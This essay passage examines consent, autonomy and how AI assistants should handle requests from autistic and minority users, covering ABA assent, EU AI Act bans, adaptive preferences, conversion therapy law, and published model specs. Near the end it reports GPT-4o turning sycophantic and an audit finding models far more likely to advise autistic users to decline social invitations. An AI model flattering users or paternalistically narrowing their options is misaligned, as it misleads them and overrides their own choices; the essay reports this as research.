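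Two of the properties conflict over how often the assistant should ask. For consent to be fully specific, the assistant would have to ask permission every time his diagnosis might affect an answer. At 20 times a week, that would be more than a thousand questions a year. He would soon click yes without reading, and his consent would be neither informed nor voluntary. Im and colleagues concede that enforcing consent everywhere would have "extraordinary costs" for users. A single question on the first day ("May I use what you tell me to personalise my answers?") is easy to answer, but it covers almost anything.

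As a compromise, the assistant could ask once for each broad kind of use, such as noise and lighting, work, or relationships, and then tell him whenever the note has changed a recommendation. The categories will be rough, since drinks with colleagues are both work and social life. Telling him afterwards also isn't affirmative consent, which should come first. But for advice, unlike for posting someone's photo online, afterwards is usually soon enough, because he can still read "I suggested resting partly because you told me you're autistic", disagree, and go to the bar.

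### Assent: reading a yes or no from behaviour

A four-year-old who barely speaks can't give informed consent. The law lets a parent consent for the child, and behaviour analysts call the child's own willingness "assent". Their ethics code defines assent as words or other communicative behaviour, from someone who can't give informed consent, that therapists can take as willingness to participate. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes that the code calls for assent only "when relevant". That leaves much to the therapist's judgement. Allen and colleagues think assent is always relevant. They also cite a review of 187 behaviour-analytic studies that included assent procedures, of which only 28 (15%) described them in detail, so therapists have few tested methods to copy.

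*Before the Potty Party*, a guide to toilet training, lists four simple ways to check whether a child agrees. The therapist can ask the child, watch whether the child walks into the bathroom willingly, offer a happy or sad face to stick on a picture of the bathroom, or let the child try one part of the routine first. In *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis*, McComas, Wilczynski and colleagues (2025) add that enthusiasm, distress, loss of interest and refusal all express a preference. They also recommend giving children a choice of teaching methods. For example, a child can learn that a red card means lessons at the table and a blue card means lessons on the floor, then pick a card.

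These signs can mislead. A child may walk into the bathroom out of habit. Worse, a child who has spent years learning that refusal never works may stop refusing, and a therapist could mistake this for willingness. Therapists therefore have to look for signs of interest as well as a lack of protest.

When a child withdraws assent, the therapist stops pressing the demand and tries to find out what was wrong with it. If a girl pushes her toothbrush away, the therapist might put it down, try a softer brush or a different toothpaste, or move the lesson to a time when she is less tired. The therapist can also teach her a clearer way to say no, such as handing over a card that means "stop". *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* cites a review of 39 studies on handling behaviour like hers without escape extinction (keeping up the demand), so therapists have alternatives.

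McComas and colleagues would let a therapist override a refusal only for an "overwhelmingly compelling reason", such as safety or long-term quality of life. They also say that children may not hurt others, even if the behavior is part of their autism. Safety is a fairly clear reason, but long-term quality of life could justify almost anything. People who want to reduce stimming because others will be unkind about it are also thinking about the child's future. McComas and colleagues ask therapists to challenge their own assumptions first, which is good advice, but the therapist still makes the decision. It would help to ask what the child loses if the adults wait. Teeth decay in the meantime, but a boy who doesn't look people in the eye this year can learn to do it later if he ever wants to.

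Practitioners also worry about lost teaching time. If every "no" ends the lesson, a child who needs hundreds of repetitions to learn a word may never get them. McComas and colleagues call this concern valid, but answer that a child under high stress learns poorly, and that forcing a child to put up with something unpleasant can bring on meltdowns and aggression, which also use up teaching time. Their answer is plausible, but it doesn't show that avoiding these problems makes up for the lost teaching time, and they acknowledge that most of their suggestions are untested. For a child who refuses nearly everything, the loss could be large, and a therapist who respects each refusal still has to keep looking for a version of the lesson the child will accept.

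### The parent who wants eye contact

A parent who asks an assistant for a programme to teach their son to make eye contact has the legal authority to decide, but the decision may not respect the child. The assistant can't see the boy's face or notice that he has left the table. Only the parent can tell whether he assents, so anything the assistant writes has to explain how to recognise when he does and when he doesn't.

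The assistant should first ask what the eye contact is for. If the parent wants to know whether the boy is listening, they can ask him a question and let him answer while he looks at his train. If they want him to have friends, meeting another child who loves trains will probably help him more than eye contact drills. If a therapist set the goal, the parent can ask what purpose it serves and what happens in the session when he turns away.

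The parent may not know that most of the autistic adults in Baiden and colleagues' survey rejected this goal. McComas and colleagues add that non-autistic people often look away when they are anxious or thinking hard, and that it is a double standard to treat the same behaviour as a symptom in autistic people. An assistant can tell the parent this in two sentences without accusing anyone of cruelty.

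If the parent still wants a programme, the assistant could suggest games in which faces are part of the fun, such as peekaboo or blowing bubbles. The adult would pause when the boy turns away, and he would get the bubbles whether or not he looks. The assistant should decline to write a drill that withholds his snack until he holds a gaze for three seconds, because he is in no danger and turning his head may be his only way to refuse.

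The best objection is that the parent knows the boy and the assistant doesn't. A parent who is refused may also find a harsher programme elsewhere. Both are reasons for the assistant to help and to explain, and the bubbles game does more for this parent than a lecture would. But neither justifies writing the drill, because the boy has an interest in being able to say no, however well his parent knows him. His age also matters, since a fourteen-year-old who wants to practise eye contact before an interview can make the request himself.

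### Coaches that an employer or school installs

Employers and schools can also request coaching for someone else. A call centre might give its staff a program that monitors their calls and flashes "sound warmer" on the screen. Each employee has clicked "I agree", but anyone who refused might have worried what the manager would think. This kind of consent is already suspect under European data protection law. Under an explanatory recital of the GDPR, quoted in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, consent should not count as a legal basis for processing someone's data when there is a clear imbalance between that person and whoever controls the data.

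The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some of these tools. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban responds to the imbalance of power in those places. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* apply the ban to particular cases but aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

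| Tool | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A call centre uses webcams and voice analysis to track employees' anger | Banned |
| The same technology serves only for an employee's own training; personnel managers never see the results, and they can't affect promotion | Allowed |
| Software reads the mood of a team from voices and faces in video calls, to prevent conflict | Banned |
| Software infers emotion from the way someone types | Banned at work or in education |
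| Software infers emotion from the wording of a text | Outside the ban |
| A student chooses a language app that reads emotions | Outside the ban |
| A school requires students to use that app | Banned |
| Emotion recognition assists an autistic employee or student | Allowed, under the medical exception |

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and movements. So the call-centre program breaks the law if it infers from employees' voices how they feel and their managers can see the results. A company could install an email coach that scores everyone's messages for warmth without breaking this rule, though data protection law would still apply. The employee with the blunt emails faces much the same pressure either way. Limiting the ban to biometric data makes more sense as a response to unreliable technology, because the Act's drafters doubted that software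 can read emotions from faces and voices across different cultures, or even in one person at different times.

The medical exception is narrow. The European Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and rules out general monitoring of stress, burnout or wellbeing, but it allows tools that help autistic employees or students understand what colleagues or classmates feel. An ordinary AI assistant that interpreted faces in a meeting probably wouldn't qualify, because it isn't a certified device. Such a tool also reads the emotions of colleagues who may not have agreed to it.

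An employee's consent doesn't lift the ban on programs that monitor their mood at work, since medical and safety reasons are the only exceptions. The EU treats consent differently in a newer prohibition on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that prohibition doesn't apply if the person shown has given free, specific, informed and explicit consent. The difference is easier to defend if one expects employees to agree to whatever their employer suggests.

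A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies if the system is meant to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so, and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is a mental health chatbot that takes advantage of disabled users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. Temporary unemployment can count as a vulnerable situation, so a company that used AI to sell worthless accent courses to people who had just lost their jobs might break this rule.

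The programmer whose assistant tells him to skip the drinks would have a weak case. The assistant doesn't target his disability, and one missed evening isn't significant harm. Years of such advice could make his case stronger, particularly if the developer knew about the pattern and didn't correct it. The Commission says developers who knowingly leave harmful discrimination uncorrected should count as exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but it says this about people in poverty, and it is unclear whether the same reasoning covers disability.

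The Act's rule on exploitation does little to restrict the eye-contact programme. Under Recital 29, the rule doesn't affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards. The recital gives the explicit consent of a patient's legal representative as an example of meeting those standards, but doesn't mention the child's assent.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 kept these bans and added the one on intimate images and another on child sexual abuse material. Both new bans apply from 2 December 2026. The law also postponed the stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, which include emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban, such as the call centre's private training tool. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

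### Is an adult's own request enough?

When an adult asks for help with their own behaviour, an assistant has good reason to give it without questioning the request. The user has said what they want, knows their own situation far better than the assistant does, and can reject the result. Asking every user who wants a more polite email whether they really want to be polite would be slow and insulting.

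That case holds only if the user's request covers what the assistant does. The request covers softening the email, but not deleting a deadline, making a permanent change of style or reporting to the user's manager.

Consent is less clear when a job depends on the change. Suppose the blunt employee writes, "My manager says I'll be fired if I don't sound friendlier. Fix this email." On Im and colleagues' account, consent needs both freedom and a real desire, and he may have neither. But refusing to help wouldn't remove the manager's threat, and it would leave him with a worse email. A patient who agrees to surgery to avoid dying is under more pressure, and surgeons still accept that patient's consent as valid.

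Who applies the pressure matters more. The surgeon didn't cause the illness, and an assistant he opened on his own phone didn't threaten to fire him. But if his employer bought the coach and reads its scores, the employer both wants him to agree and can punish him for refusing, so his agreement counts for much less. Similarly, the imbalance described in the GDPR recital is between the person who consents and whoever controls the data.

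An assistant often won't know about the threat. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* describes the legal scholar Alexander's distinction between wronging someone, which means acting without their real consent, and being to blame, which means acting without believing that they had consented. If an assistant softens an email for a user who never mentions his manager, its developer is hardly to blame for not knowing about the threat.

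Once he mentions it, the assistant has a reason to do more than he asked, as long as it does what he asked first. It can soften the email while keeping the deadline and the facts, then offer to draft a short note asking the manager which messages caused trouble and what a friendly one would look like. If he has told it that he is autistic, it can mention that he may be entitled to adjustments at work, and that he would probably have to tell his employer about his diagnosis to ask for them.

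## User-defined goals: wishes formed under social pressure

An employee whose manager threatens to fire him over the tone of his emails may not care how warm they sound. He wants to keep his job, and he knows that is why he is asking for help. Other users have come to want the change itself. An office worker who asks how to stop flapping their hands may be sick of the habit, but might never have minded it without years of stares. Both are adults who have asked for help, but it is less clear how far an assistant should defer in the second case, where other people's disapproval may have produced the wish itself.

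On the simplest rule, it should defer completely. The assistant helps with whatever goal the user sets, as long as nobody else gets hurt.

### The case for taking users at their word

The office worker knows their own job and habits far better than an assistant that has read one paragraph about them.

Second-guessing people's wishes also has a bad record when they belong to a minority. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that overriding oppressed people's choices often leaves them worse off, even when the choices follow an oppressive norm. Her examples include Uma Narayan's case of women who veil partly because they live off a shrine that attracts money only while they look pure. A reformer who closed the shrine to free them would take away their income. Restrictions on beauty treatments might reduce sexism, but they could also deprive disabled women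 of a way to resist being seen as sexless and reinforce the idea that women need others to decide for them.

An assistant doesn't help by telling a speaker to be proud of their accent if callers keep hanging up on them. If it softens most people's emails on request but asks autistic users who make the same request whether they have internalised prejudice, it treats autistic users as less able to run their own lives.

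This is a strong case against refusing or obstructing, but a weaker one against asking a question or mentioning a fact, since the user can easily ignore either. The rule also doesn't settle what the assistant should do when a user has conflicting wishes. The worker, for example, may want to flap and also want to be rid of the urge.

### When a wish is one's own

Harry Frankfurt's theory of autonomy deals with this conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that he thinks people have desires about their desires, and that a desire is autonomous when the person wholeheartedly identifies with it at this higher level. On this view, if the worker has thought it over and fully stands behind the wish to keep still, the assistant should help with that wish.

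The main objection is that outside pressure can produce the higher-order desire too. A hypnotist could make someone want to keep still and also wholeheartedly endorse that wish. Ordinary upbringing can have a similar effect. Thomas Hill described a Deferential Wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and treats her own friendships as insignificant compared with his wishes. She seems to have no doubts about any of this, so she passes Frankfurt's test.

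John Christman considers a desire authentic if the person could reflect on how they came to have it without feeling alienated from it, meaning that they wouldn't condemn it or recoil from it. Suppose a man began to hate his accent when a teacher made him repeat a word while the class laughed. His wish to sound different is inauthentic if remembering this makes him angry that he still has it, but authentic if the memory doesn't bother him and he would still like people to understand him on the phone.

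Paul Benson objects that some people have absorbed a norm too deeply for this to work. He imagines a successful, popular college student who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and who spends a lot of time and money on her hair and body. She might look back on how she learned to care about her appearance and see nothing wrong.

Relational accounts of autonomy give more weight to a person's circumstances. In some, other people matter only because they can strengthen or damage someone's ability to reflect. In others, decent circumstances are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people must have real power over the direction of their lives, so a slave lacks autonomy however clearly he thinks. Natalie Stoljar holds that they must be able to defy oppressive norms without loss, so a speaker who loses jobs by keeping an accent doesn't meet her condition.

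Khader objects that the stronger accounts make every oppressed person less autonomous by definition. Autonomy is the usual reason for not overruling people, so these theories weaken the protection of those who are already overruled most. Defenders answer that something else, such as rationality, can protect people from coercion. Khader replies that the theory then adds little, because we can already say that oppressed people lack opportunity. Her description is more useful to an assistant. The speaker lacks employers who will hire them as they are, which is a reason to help them find some but not to doubt their judgement.

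### Adaptive preferences

Jon Elster's standard example is a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he didn't want them anyway. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The change happens unconsciously and spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. But many harmless preferences start this way. A failed concert pianist may come to love teaching through much the same process, and few people would tell her to distrust that love.

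Martha Nussbaum's version adds a judgement about what the person has settled for. She describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but something women have to put up with. Lifelong habit had led her to expect no better. Nussbaum's added judgement explains why Vasanti's case is worse than the pianist's, but someone has to decide which lives are worse, and that person may be wrong about lives unlike their own.

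In Khader's own account, adaptive preferences can be autonomous. The women at the shrine may have judged correctly that veiling is the best bargain open to them. In that case, a helper should improve their options and consult them about how. Her account still relies on a weak standard of what is good for people, so it reduces the problem with Nussbaum's version but doesn't remove it.

Elizabeth Barnes warns that people use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss what disabled people say. *Precis of The Minority Body*, her summary of her book, argues that when disabled people say they value being disabled, we usually have no good grounds for calling that preference adaptive. She calls the dismissal a testimonial injustice, which means giving someone's word too little weight because of prejudice. The diagnosis can also be circular, because calling these people's contentment adaptive in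 Nussbaum's sense requires already believing that disability is worse, which they deny.

Barnes writes only about physical disability, but her warning about testimony is useful for autism too. If an autistic man is happy to flap his hands, people may tell him that he has merely got used to it, and if he wants to stop, others may tell him that he has internalised prejudice. In both cases, they replace his account of himself with a theory about people like him.

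*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) separates two meanings of the term. An adaptive preference can be a poor guide to what is good for the person or to what others owe them. Suppose an autistic employee says he can manage without a quiet desk. He may be right about his own comfort and still be entitled to the desk. So an assistant can believe what a user says about his own life and also mention that he could ask for more.

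### Suspect norms and the helper's complicity

These theories concern the person who wants to change, but in 1998 the philosopher Maggie Little asked what duties the helper has, using cosmetic surgery as her example. Amadio (2010) summarises her answer in *Are Cosmetic Surgeons Complicit in Promoting Suspect Norms of Beauty?* Some critics see the patient as a victim of cultural and commercial pressure, while others stress that surgery relieves suffering whatever its cause. Little accepts both points, so she holds that surgeons have a duty to relieve the suffering and a duty to resist the norm that caused it, and that these duties can conflict.

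Little calls a norm suspect if its content is "steeped in injustice". Surgery to make Black people look white serves a suspect norm, because the value people attach to whiteness comes from a long history of oppression. A man who wants surgery on his protruding ears also feels social pressure, but nobody has systematically oppressed people with ears like his. Amadio points out that noses are harder to classify, because their shape often marks ethnicity.

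Little considers a helper complicit when they endorse, promote or unduly benefit from a suspect norm, even if they only mean to relieve suffering. A surgeon's standing increases the risk, since an operation in a clinic can look like treatment for a defect. Little's ideal surgeon still operates occasionally, when she sees "no other path out of true suffering". She never suggests these operations, and she helps patients look for other options and speaks out against the pressure on them.

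Applied to an assistant, this would mean:

- **Doing the task.** It can help a user comply with a suspect norm when refusing would leave them worse off.
- **Not volunteering the change.** If a user wants help with the slides for a talk, it shouldn't add that they ought to keep their hands still.
- **Describing the change accurately.** "This will sound more American" is accurate. "This will sound better" endorses the norm.
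- **Mentioning another option once.** If an adjustment at work might solve the problem, it can say so and then get on with the request.

An assistant can be more sparing than Little's surgeon because rewriting an email is much less drastic than surgery. But its unprompted suggestions matter more than a surgeon's because they reach many more people.

Amadio thinks it unreasonable to demand that surgeons campaign against their own profession. He prefers that they promote a wider range of looks as normal without turning patients away. An assistant that attached a lecture on racism to every accent exercise would make the same mistake, and it would be lecturing the people racism already hurts. Amadio also cites Ravelingien and colleagues, who argue that respecting patients' autonomy means letting them share the blame. That is fair in principle, but someone who would otherwise lose their income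 bears only a small share.

The philosopher Heather Widdows argues that beauty choices also harm people who take no part in them, and that we should treat beauty, like smoking, as a matter of public health. By this reasoning, each person who drops an accent makes the remaining accents stand out a little more. But one speaker's choice has a tiny effect on everyone else and may greatly affect their own prospects. The argument is therefore relevant to what a developer builds into a product for everyone, but it gives little reason to refuse an individual's request.

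### The worker who wants to stop hand-flapping

The office worker may want to stop flapping, or may only want people to stop punishing them for it. An assistant can find out by asking, "If nobody at work minded, would you still want to stop?"

If the answer is no, the assistant can start by suggesting changes at work. The worker might tell two trusted colleagues why they flap, ask for a desk that faces the wall, or turn the camera off during long calls. If their manager has complained, the assistant can help them write back to explain that flapping helps them concentrate and to ask what problem it has caused.

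If the user says yes, perhaps because their wrists ache, the assistant can help them cut down. Keeping still by willpower takes attention away from the meeting, so a substitute that gives a similar sensation, such as squeezing putty under the table, may work better. The user could try it in one weekly meeting and see whether they still follow the discussion.

Some people won't be able to answer because they can't imagine a workplace where nobody minds. This is Benson's problem again, but the assistant should still help. The worker can try keeping still for a month and then go back to flapping. The assistant should mention that many autistic people find stimming useful, and that researchers don't yet know how much harm long-term masking does.

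*Transporting the Burden of Justification* (Ashley, 2022) takes a stricter view. Ashley, a legal scholar and bioethicist, regards flapping as value-neutral communication and thinks discouraging it is unethical unless something else justifies it. Ashley is criticizing ABA, and adds that autistic communities do want help finding work and making friends on their own terms. The worker's request could fit that description. But Ashley judges a practice by how the whole group understands itself, not by what one member wants. Applied to this request, that standard would let other autistic people veto what the worker does with their own hands.

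### The speaker who wants to lose an accent

A speaker who wants to change their accent may want listeners to understand them, or may want to sound as if they came from somewhere else. These goals are separate, since the linguists Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing showed in the 1990s that listeners can understand every word of speech they rate as heavily accented.

The assistant can therefore ask which words listeners mishear. If callers keep hearing "fifteen" as "fifty", the speaker can practise stressing the second syllable. This would help with almost any listener, and it doesn't require the assistant to treat one accent as superior. Learning to sound native takes much longer, and few adults manage it. It may not end the prejudice either, if Flores and Rosa are right about how listeners judge racial-minority speakers. The assistant can still help someone who wants to sound native, but it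 shouldn't promise that employers will start calling back.

Whether the norm is suspect depends on the accent and on who objects to it. Colleagues in Texas who ask a Scottish engineer to slow down are probably just having trouble following him. If a caller has understood everything said in an Indian accent but still demands "someone who speaks English", the case is closer to Little's example of surgery to look white. Even then, the speaker can reasonably want to change. Unlike surgery, accent training usually lets people keep their first accent for home while they learn another for work. Speech therapists in the United States commonly treat it as an elective service and don't regard an accent as a disorder. This avoids implying that the person has a defect, as Little worries that surgery in a clinic does.

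Companies such as Sanas sell software that alters a call-centre worker's accent as they speak, so that the customer hears an accent closer to American English, for example. In one way this demands less of the worker than accent training, because they don't have to practise, their own speech doesn't change, and they can switch the software off at the end of a shift. It may also spare them some abuse.

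But the software removes any need for customers to get used to other accents, and the firms that sell and use it profit from customers' dislike of them. Little's phrase about unduly benefiting fits best here. Some customers may struggle to follow an unfamiliar accent, so not all of the profit comes from prejudice. A worker who installs the program for their own relief has made a choice much like the speaker's. If an employer switches it on for the whole call centre, the workers' agreement means less, for the same reasons as with any coach an employer installs. The seller can at least avoid calling the result "neutral", since everybody has an accent.

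### The user who wants to stop being attracted to the same sex

No therapy is known to change sexual orientation. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in the US Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), cites a report in which the American Psychological Association found no empirical evidence that any therapy in childhood alters adult same-sex orientation. She also describes a broad consensus in the medical profession that conversion therapy, which tries to change orientation or gender identity, is ineffective and harmful.

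Former clients report depression, self-hatred, suicidal thoughts, loss of faith and damaged family relationships. Some felt better at first and worse later. Jackson attributes the harm both to therapists telling clients that something about them needs fixing and to their setting a goal clients can't reach, so that clients blame themselves for failing. Mathew Shurka, a former client, had this therapy as a child. His therapists decided that his mother had caused his orientation and told him to avoid speaking to her, and he hardly spoke to her for three years.

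These accounts can't show exactly how much harm the therapy does, because many clients were also under pressure from their families or churches. Larger surveys have a similar weakness. Ashley cites one in which 3,869 transgender adults recalled attempts to change their gender identity and 15,882 did not. The odds of ever having attempted suicide were 127% higher in the first group. The survey compared people at one point in time, so it can't establish that these attempts caused the difference. Its figures also concern gender identity, so they can't be applied to sexual orientation.

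The case tested something close to the rule that a helper should serve whatever goal the client sets. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, uses only talk therapy and says she helps clients reach their own stated goals, including reducing unwanted attractions. A 2019 state law banned licensed counsellors from offering conversion therapy to minors. On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, discriminates by viewpoint, because it lets her help a teenager accept being gay but not help him try to change.

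The justices sent the case back to the lower courts, which must now apply strict scrutiny, meaning Colorado would have to prove that its ban is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the court, reported a strong hint that the ban would fail. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026), 27 states have full or partial bans, and the ruling casts doubt on similar laws. Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority, wrote that a law that didn't favour one viewpoint would raise a harder question. Jackson would have let states regulate the therapy like any other medical treatment.

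Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in the majority opinion against enforcing professional consensus by law. Colorado's reasoning would have allowed a state to ban counsellors from affirming gay clients after the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. This is a good argument about what governments may forbid, but it doesn't show that conversion therapy works, and the Court didn't claim that it does.

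The ruling also leaves open how an assistant should answer an adult. Colorado's law covered only minors, and the state conceded that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice Chiles wants to give. Canada's criminal ban on conversion therapy, in force since 2022, also covers consenting adults.

Where the law permits the therapy, Ashley's main argument still gives a reason not to provide it. It concerns transgender conversion practices, but Ashley applies it equally to gay ones:

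1. Clinicians have public authority, so their practices should treat everyone as free and equal.
2. A practice fails this test if it serves no legitimate clinical purpose, or if it conflicts with how the community concerned understands itself.
3. The burden of justification then falls on the people who offer the practice, who must show that its results are far better than those of the alternatives. Equal results aren't enough, because one option is demeaning and the other isn't.
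4. They can't count escape from prejudice as a benefit, because that would give bigots a veto. Nobody should tell parents to bleach a child's skin to protect the child from racism.

This argument is strong because opponents of the therapy don't have to prove harm, so doubts about the surveys don't help its defenders, who have no good evidence that it works. But the fourth step is too strict for individual requests. It would also rule out helping a speaker change an accent to get past prejudiced employers, a case that Little's account handles better.

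Ashley also doubts that anyone's consent to such practices can be trusted, because the wish to change probably always comes from prejudice. But on Marilyn Friedman's account of autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people can autonomously follow a religious norm even when it requires great sacrifice, if it reflects what they really care about. A devout man may have thought about his faith for longer than his critics have, and telling him that his wish can't be his own repeats the dismissal that Barnes describes. The assistant doesn't need to settle whether the wish is his own, though, because there is no known way to grant it even if it is.

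If a religious man asks for help to stop being attracted to men, the assistant should say plainly that no known method works and that people have been harmed trying, and it should decline to write a programme. It can then ask what makes the attraction hard to live with. He may be afraid of losing his parents, his church or his marriage, and the assistant can help with each of these. It can also mention that some gay believers have kept their faith. If he has decided to be celibate, the assistant can help him plan a life that includes close friends, as it might for someone entering a monastery, because celibacy is a choice about conduct that he can later reverse, but it shouldn't tell him that the attraction will fade.

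### Why the three requests get different answers

All three users may be responding to prejudice, and any of them may sincerely want the change. What separates their requests is mostly practical.

| | Stop flapping at work | Change an accent | Stop same-sex attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it possible? | Often, for limited periods | Partly; clearer speech is realistic, sounding native rarely is | No known method works |
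| What does it cost? | Attention and a way to stay calm | Months of practice, and perhaps a sense of belonging | Former clients report depression, shame and suicidal thoughts |
| Can the user undo it? | Usually, by flapping again | Usually, by going back to the first accent | They can stop trying, but the harm may last |
| Would changing the setting do instead? | Yes, if the only problem is how colleagues react | Often, if listeners can already follow | Largely, if the distress comes from rejection; less so if it comes from the user's own beliefs |

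The last row is the hardest to act on because the user often can't change the setting. The worker can't choose their colleagues, and the speaker may need a job this month. An assistant has reason to mention adjustments and other employers, since a fairer workplace may be possible, but that possibility is a poor reason to withhold help.

The first three rows also depend on current knowledge. If someone invented a safe, reversible version of the pill in Wilkenfeld and McCarthy's thought experiment, an assistant could no longer tell an adult that the change was impossible or dangerous. Little's account would then apply to him much as it does to the speaker. The assistant could tell him how to get the pill but shouldn't be the one to suggest it.

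## What AI assistants are told to do and what they do

How a developer trains an assistant largely determines whether it suggests changes that nobody asked for or argues against changes that somebody wants. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long descriptions of the behaviour they want, but their models don't always follow them. Researchers have found assistants that are overprotective of autistic users and assistants that coach them to blend in.

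### The written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, in the version dated 27 October 2025, ranks the instructions a model may receive (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by settings that only OpenAI can change, instructions from whoever built the product, instructions from the user, and defaults that give way as soon as the context suggests something else. OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the bottom of this ranking, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

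An employee who opens ChatGPT on his own phone and asks for a less blunt email should therefore get one. If he wants to keep every sharp word, the assistant may politely object when this seems likely to hurt him, but the decision is his. If his employer has built an email coach on one of OpenAI's models, the employer's instructions outrank his, so a standing order to keep all messages warm would override his request to leave a draft alone. OpenAI expects companies that restrict their users too much to lose business to competitors. That may protect people who can switch assistants, but an employee doesn't choose his employer's email coach.

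Under a less conspicuous rule, an assistant given an ambiguous request should generally assume that the user's goals and preferences are "similar to an average, reasonable human being". This spares people many pointless questions, but it also builds a majority norm into the default. Suppose the employee writes only "make this email better". The average person would probably want it politer, so the assistant makes it politer, even if the employee likes being direct and only wanted the typos fixed. He can overrule the default by saying so, which people with ordinary preferences don't have to do.

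OpenAI also limits how far an assistant should take over from its users. A fixed rule tells it to support people's ties to the wider world and to help them "build tools" instead of making their decisions for them. The examples concern friendship and romance, such as a user who wants to stop talking to all their friends. Applied to email, the rule favours help that leaves the employee better able to write the next one, though it hardly requires a lesson with every draft. The assistant also shouldn't grant every wish users have about themselves. When a user who hates their body asks how to starve without anyone noticing, the assistant in the Spec's example declines and offers to suggest alternatives.

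OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 version added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and another on 18 August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the assistant's own limits. The notes list nothing new about adults' autonomy, so the rules on it have probably stayed much the same.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on ranking and more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing as well as what they want now. Anthropic considers flattery corrosive and moralising disrespectful. Relying on Claude is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection. An engineer who never wants to think about tone again can have Claude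 write every email, but if someone says they want to write better, Claude should help them learn.

Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, which counts against giving every message the same friendly tone. It says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Softening the email passes this test because the employee asked for it, but dropping his deadline without telling him fails.

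In their written guidelines, the companies differ most over what to do when a user hasn't said what he wants. OpenAI defaults to what the average person would want, while Anthropic relies on Claude's judgment of what this particular user wants. When the user provides only a one-paragraph email, the two approaches may differ very little, because Claude's guess about him also comes from training on what most people write and prefer.

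These rules help only if the models follow them, and OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its models don't yet fully do so. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, although the Spec discouraged this. OpenAI attributed the change partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In tests OpenAI published in March 2026, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Spec, which OpenAI reports is higher than earlier models scored. But an overall score can't show whether a model softens emails that nobody asked it to soften.

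### How advice changes when a user discloses autism

Another fixed rule of OpenAI's requires the assistant to consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and hold similar cases to the same standard. In the Spec's example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem should get the same mark whether the student's name is Mike or Maria. Autism is a harder case, because people who mention it usually expect it to affect the advice. Mentioning it can also affect the tone of the reply. Wohn and colleagues recall an older test in which a user introduced himself as an autistic dad and the model replied, "I'm sorry to hear that."

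Their own audit measured the effect on the advice. They collected 12 common stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted, obsessive, dangerous, creative or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options, for example whether to join colleagues for drinks after a draining day or go home and rest. Six language models then wrote 20 variations each, for a total of 120 dilemmas per stereotype.

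Every model answered every dilemma ten times in each of four versions, giving about 345,000 answers in total. In the first version the user said they were autistic, and in the second they said nothing about themselves. In the third they claimed the stereotyped trait ("I have poor social skills"), and in the fourth they claimed its opposite.

The versions with stated traits help explain any difference that disclosure makes. If a model tells self-described introverts to go home and extroverts to go to the bar, its advice on that dilemma depends on introversion. If the word "autistic" then shifts its advice on the same dilemmas toward what it tells introverts, the model is probably treating autistic people as introverts. The stated traits changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, so most of the dilemmas worked as intended.

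To measure the effect of disclosure, Wohn's team took the share of answers recommending a given option with and without it, and divided the difference by the larger share:

$$\Delta = \frac{|P_{\text{disclosed}} - P_{\text{undisclosed}}|}{\max(P_{\text{disclosed}},\, P_{\text{undisclosed}})}$$

The largest gap was in the dilemmas about social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining 74.4% of the time when the user had disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time when they hadn't, a gap of (74.4 − 15.5)/74.4, or 0.79. The other five models had gaps of 0.41 to 0.53. This measure can make small differences look big, since a rise from 5% to 10% gives 0.5, but the rise from 15.5% to 74.4% is also large in absolute terms. On average, disclosure made the models about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining.

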